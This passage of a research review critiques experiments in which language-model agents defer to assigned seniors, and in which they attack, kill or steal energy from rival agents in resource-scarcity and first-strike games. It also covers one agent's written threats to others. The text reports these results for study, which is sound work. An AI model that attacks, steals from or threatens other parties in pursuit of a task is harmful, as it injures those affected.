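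Each row of the table covers about 500 trials. The first model was always GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The second was either another copy of it or GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

| Second model | Roles | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
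| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | None mentioned | 76% | 75% |

Roles clearly affected deference between two copies of the same model. In the mixed pairs, calling GPT-4.1-nano the senior halved its deference, but calling it the junior had little effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred about equally often whatever its role.

Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh assigned status, but the table supports this only weakly. When the mixed pairs had equal roles, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, which would be surprising if weaker models recognised and followed stronger ones. The mixed pairs may have high rates of deference simply because two different models probably disagree more often than two copies of one model do. If both models give the same first rating, neither can move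 towards the other, so the trial can't count as deference. Counting only the trials that began with a disagreement would remove this problem.

The wording of the roles also affected deference. In a pilot study, Barkett described only the partners' credentials and expertise, and the gap in deference was 6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The 35-point gap between the two copies appeared after he named one the team leader and stated whose judgment should take precedence. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* interprets this as instruction-following more than sensitivity to social standing. Low-ranking hens, by contrast, learn from earlier encounters whom to avoid.

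These trials had no stakes either. Neither model gained by keeping its rating or lost anything by disagreeing, and no pair met twice. The experiment shows that assigned ranks can produce deference, but it can't show that they reduce conflict. Testing that would require the same "senior" and "junior" models to play a repeated Hawk-Dove game, with a comparison group that has no roles. If the juniors yielded and fights became rarer, the roles would have the same effect as ranks in Chicken Coop. The experimenter could then remove the role descriptions to test whether the record of past rounds was enough to maintain the hierarchy.

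### The training-data objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming-game results may only reflect the models' training text. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would end.

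They also object that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which makes that name more likely to succeed again. If so, it is no surprise that agents stick with it.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend that rule as a standard part of naming games. They argue that it works within a pair, while they asked how pairs that first agree on different names come to share one. The rule also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why groups favour some of them.

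The researchers argue that the models were not following a script remembered from training data. When asked what game they were playing, every model tested described one between two players, not a population. The best policy in a two-player game is to stick with the first successful name, but in a large group this would hinder agreement because different pairs would stick with different names. The researchers add that a model following a remembered script should ignore committed minorities, yet such minorities changed the convention.

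The arithmetic of the Q and M game supports part of this reply. If agents always repeat their choice after a match and always switch after a mismatch, the group stays as divided as it began, so knowing the sensible move in a two-player game isn't enough to produce agreement. But a model could have learned those habits from its training text, and the group's agreement would then come from many agents applying them to different histories. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility and don't consider it a problem. Their results are good evidence that the group's choice of letter depends on interaction, but much weaker evidence that each agent invented its own way of responding.

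The objection is more serious for turn-taking and status. Many texts recommend alternating in Battle of the Sexes or deferring to a senior colleague, whereas no text can tell a group whether to choose Q or M. Barkett acknowledges that his models were almost certainly trained on accounts of the 1970s experiment. MAD Chairs was supposed to be new to game theory, but Santos-Lang and Homan noticed that the models still tried to imitate published game theory when justifying their moves.

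### Separating recall from a response to incentives

Barrie and Törnberg point out that relabelling a familiar game probably won't stop a model from relying on recall, because it can still recognise the game's structure. A better test keeps the familiar description but changes the payoffs so that the usual answer becomes a bad one. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) compares a model that relies on shallow recall to a student who has memorised answers for a game theory exam and fails when the payoffs or available actions change.

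*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes tests of this kind. One uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting normally pays nothing, but in the altered version it pays 40. A player responding to the payoffs should now reject any offer below 40, while a model relying on recall should treat both versions alike. Another test alters the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating always pays more.

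A similar test for turn-taking could use Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 2 and 1, and deduct 1 unit from each player whenever the pair attends a different event from the round before. Alternating every round would then earn each player an average of 0.5 units per round. Staying with one event would earn one player 2 and the other 1, so both would do better by not alternating. If a pair still alternated every round, it would be following a familiar pattern that left both players worse off, whereas a pair that alternated only in the ordinary game would at least be responding to the payoffs.

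That pair could still have picked up its reasoning from textbooks. To rule this out, researchers would have to control what the model learned in training. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* suggests comparing models trained with and without the social psychology literature. If both deferred to seniors equally often, they couldn't simply be repeating published experiments. But the models trained without that literature would still have learned from ordinary writing about bosses, queues and fair shares, so the comparison couldn't show that a convention arose independently of human ones.

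## Language-model agents: attacks over scarce resources

A language model loses nothing by adopting its partner's letter or film rating. In other experiments, language-model agents can kill a rival, steal its energy or end a game by attacking first.

### Two agents with no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays still and 2 if it moves. It gains 50 from each food source and dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to a neighbour, or attack and kill the neighbour to take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but gives the agents no goal, not even survival.

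Over 1,000 steps in a world where food grew back, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, mostly when they shared less, while GPT-4.1 mini agents rarely shared and never attacked.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They also ran these trials with an extra sentence in the prompt telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table shows the proportion of trials with an attack and the proportion with sharing.

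| Model | Attack, standard prompt | Attack, "game" prompt | Sharing, standard prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
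| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but the percentages and standard deviations imply only six per model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore went from attacking in five of six trials to attacking in one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise about 8% of the time. The zeros are also weak evidence, since a model that attacks in 30% of trials has a 12% chance of never attacking in six.

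Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when the prompt presented the task as a game. But the model might just associate such games with cooperation. The paper's text swaps Gemini 2.5 Flash's results for the two prompts relative to its table, so one of them is wrong. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in these trials, and Flash attacked as often as the larger Pro under the standard prompt.

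Scarcity probably made GPT-4o more aggressive, but the two worlds also had different numbers of agents, and the researchers report attacks over time in one world and the share of trials with an attack in the other. Varying only the amount of food in the two-agent trials would show the effect of scarcity more clearly.

No convention could have saved the pair anything in these trials. Two agents that stay still live for about 20 steps each. If one kills the other at the start and takes its energy, the killer lives for about 40 steps, so the pair's total lifetime is the same. A rule such as "the higher-ranked one takes it" would require the other agent to accept an early death for nothing in return. Grafen expects animals to fight under these conditions. In many trials the agents instead searched for food together until both died, using energy twice as fast as if they had stayed still.

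### A game that yielding can't settle

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had copies of the same model choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The game ends after any period with an attack. The prompt ranks the outcomes for an agent, from best to worst, without assigning points:

1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
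4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

This ranking of outcomes makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, the last two outcomes are reversed, so a player whose opponent is sure to attack does best to yield. Here, that player does best to attack too, so a fixed rank can't last. The agents can't take turns attacking either, because the first attack ends the game.

Mutual restraint can last if the agents expect the game to continue. Suppose an agent gets 3 points for a surprise attack, 2 for mutual restraint, 1 if both attack and 0 if only the other attacks, and each peaceful period has a 90% chance of leading to another. Lasting peace is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points on average. If p is the probability that the other agent attacks now, attacking earns p + 3(1 − p) and restraint earns 20(1 − p), so attacking is better only if p is above 17/18, or about 94%. If the chance of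 another period is only 50%, peace is worth 4 points and the threshold falls to 50%.

Peace therefore depends on whether the agents trust each other, and neither has to accept a worse role. But the prompt doesn't specify the points or the chance of another period, so the models can't work out from it how much trust they need.

Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and unspecified versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Each model played four versions of the game 20 times each, for a total of 320 games. Every game had a limit of ten periods, but Chupilkin disclosed it only in the "known end" prompt. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack. The rates for individual models follow from the differences Chupilkin reports, and the last row follows from his counts of how many agents attacked.

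| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All games | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |
| Share of agents that attacked | 49% | 62% | 83% | 26% |

With three agents instead of two, more games would end in an attack even if each agent were no more likely to attack. But a larger share of the agents also attacked. One reason could be that restraint is riskier with two rivals. If each rival has a 30% chance of attacking, the chance that at least one does is 51%, which is just enough to make attacking worthwhile in the example with a 50% chance of another period.

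When both agents know that period 10 is the last, attacking in that period is better whatever the other does, because there is no future peace to protect. If both expect an attack in period 10, they have no peace to protect in period 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to period 1. Many agents gave this argument in their stated reasons, but only 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period, so not every agent followed it to its conclusion.

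### Why messages reduced attacks

The lower attack rate with messages is weak evidence that agents can reach a peaceful convention by talking, because the expectation of being able to communicate, or some other effect of the changed prompt, must explain most of the difference. Chupilkin argues that messages helped the agents build shared expectations, and they did exchange many pledges and appeals to trust. But agents could not read each other's messages until the next period, and nearly all the attacks came in the first. The number of games that ended in period 1 fell from 51 of 80 without messages to 33 with them, before any agent had read one.

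After a peaceful first period, messages made little difference to whether peace lasted. It held to the end in 28 of 29 such games without messages and in 46 of 47 with them.

In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed a rule that each side announce any attack one period ahead, so that both could attack together. An agent that wants to attack has no reason to follow this rule, because a surprise attack gives it its best outcome and an announced attack only its third-best. The rule might reassure an agent that already prefers peace, but it doesn't make peace more attractive.

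Chupilkin also classified the reasons that agents gave for their choices. In the basic game, 51% of the entries argued for cooperating because the end was unknown, and 28% argued for attacking first or avoiding the worst outcome. Although 65% of the runs ended in an attack, peaceful runs supplied most of the entries, because each produced 20 entries while a run with an immediate attack produced only two. Claude Sonnet's 20 peaceful runs alone account for about 60% of all entries in the basic game, so the percentages reflect Sonnet's reasoning more than the average agent's.

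### Theft and dominance in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world where agents can steal energy from one another. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid with 50 units of energy each. They lose 1 unit per step and live for at most 100 steps. They can also give energy away, reproduce, send messages and leave notes for others to find. One language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, controlled every agent. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, with each run lasting up to 3,000 steps.

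In seven of the eight versions, the prompt gave each agent personality scores, including one for dominance that ran from submissive to controlling. In one example, an agent with high dominance and low agreeableness took 10 units from a neighbour and then chose to take 20 more, although it could see six food sources. If agents like this one rank highest, the hierarchy may reflect the instructions more than anything the agents learned. The version without personality scores could show whether hierarchies form anyway, but the paper's text gives no conflict rates for it.

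To find conflicts in the logs, the researchers first used a program to sort agents into groups according to how much they had interacted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each group's log and assigned tags from a fixed list. Several of the tags concern conflict or dominance, including these three:

| Tag | Definition |
|---|---|
| Resource conflict | Several agents try to secure the same resource in one step |
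| Territory conflict | Agents' claims to the same area clash |
| Dominance hierarchy | A lasting pattern of deference or authority reinforces one agent's leadership |

Claude had to support each tag with exact quotations and a confidence score. It then checked every tag against the log a second time and confirmed, corrected or discarded it. The second check can catch careless errors, but a model that misunderstands a definition may make the same mistake twice. *TerraLingua* mentions a comparison with human assessments but doesn't report the result, so the accuracy of the tags is unknown.

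The paper's text gives few rates. In the version with plentiful food, the average score per group was 0.23 for territory conflict and 0.37 for "dominance displays", presumably the dominance hierarchy tag. Conflict and dominance were more common there than in any other version. The rate of resource conflict appears only in a bar chart, without a number. The scores are counts of tags adjusted for group size, and Claude was told to merge similar events into one entry, so one theft and fifty similar thefts could add the same amount to a group's score.

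The result for plentiful food seems to contradict Gathering, where agents fired more when apples were scarce. But the plentiful-food version also showed agents a record of their last 20 steps instead of only one. Comparing it with another version that combined the longer record with scarce food would isolate the effect of food.

In the version closest to a test of conventions, agents could write notes but couldn't see them afterwards. Claude tagged individual agents as aggressive more often than in any other version (0.12 per agent), and agents stole far more energy. This would fit the idea that written rules restrain theft, but groups in this version also had the highest score for cultural norms (0.63). The researchers take this to mean that agents kept forming norms by message but couldn't preserve them.

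The populations without readable notes also lasted longest, averaging 2,251 steps, against 1,671 in the standard version. Theft moves energy from one agent to another without destroying any, so more theft doesn't necessarily make a population die out sooner.

Agents sometimes claimed authority in writing. Late in one run, an agent left a note that ordered all agents to report to position (0, 6) and threatened those that refused. Agents replied in other notes, calling for independence. The order couldn't have brought the group together, because each agent measures positions from where it is standing. An agent that obeyed would have walked six steps north from wherever it was.

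One quarrel in the standard version looks more like a dominance contest. Two agents took energy from each other, then one announced that it was leaving to avoid conflict, and the other warned it against further hostile actions. To learn whether such a result lasts, researchers would have to count the thefts in each direction for every pair. The public logs make this possible, but agents live for at most 100 steps, so a pair has little time to settle its roles.

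### Short games and long reasoning

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 mixed-motive games, ranging from single rounds between two players to group games with hidden information. A single round of a game like Hawk-Dove can show how readily a model insists on taking the resource, but not how a rank or turn-taking develops, because the players have no earlier rounds to learn from.

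The models played each game both with and without messages, 50 times per pairing of opponents. Xie and colleagues scored the models' behaviour, stated reasoning and communication from 0 to 100. Depending on the game, the behaviour score can combine payoffs, cooperation, retaliation and other measures, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean few attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the reasoning and was also one of the players, but the researchers report that their main conclusions held when they changed the judge.

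Models built for long reasoning often communicated poorly. In the games with hidden information, GPT-5 pro averaged 92 for reasoning but 67 for communication, while people averaged 78 for reasoning and 85 for communication. A model could therefore work out a good way to share a resource and still fail to get its partner to agree.

### Agents in actual use

No study appears to have measured ranks or conventions among deployed agents that compete for a shared resource. Web crawlers, programs that automatically download pages, would be a natural subject. If crawlers from several companies overload a small website, they compete for its capacity. Each receives only slow or failed responses, which don't identify its rivals, so it can't yield to a particular rival the way Chicken Coop agents do. The overload also harms the site's owner, who isn't competing, and measures of the agents' own rewards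 would not include that harm.

The site's records could still show whether a convention exists. A researcher could check whether crawlers slow down when others arrive, whether the same ones always do so, and whether they settle into different hours of the day. A pattern could also come from rules that the owner or the companies set, so the researcher would need to compare it with those rules before concluding that the crawlers had developed it themselves.

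### Costs and a better test

None of these experiments shows that attacks fell because the agents had developed a convention. They also measure little of the harm that attacks caused. Masumori and Ikegami report how many trials included an attack, but not how long agents survived in trials with and without one. The conflict tags in *TerraLingua* don't record how much energy each victim lost or whether it starved as a result.

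Chupilkin reports when each attack came, so we can estimate how many of the ten possible peaceful periods the agents lost. The average was 6.5 in the basic game, 7.7 with three agents, 8.3 with a known end and 4.2 with messages. These averages count every peaceful period as equally valuable and exclude what an attacker gains in the last one.

A modified version of his game could test whether agents form conventions. Mutual attack would have to be the worst outcome, and the game would have to continue after an attack. Six agents could then meet repeatedly in pairs, with a record of whom they had faced and who had yielded. If attacks became rarer as pairs settled into roles or began to take turns, the experimenter could hide the opponents' names while keeping the rest of the record. If attacks then rose again, that would be good evidence that agents had been attacking less because they recognised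 their opponents, since agents that had become more cautious towards everyone would still rarely attack.
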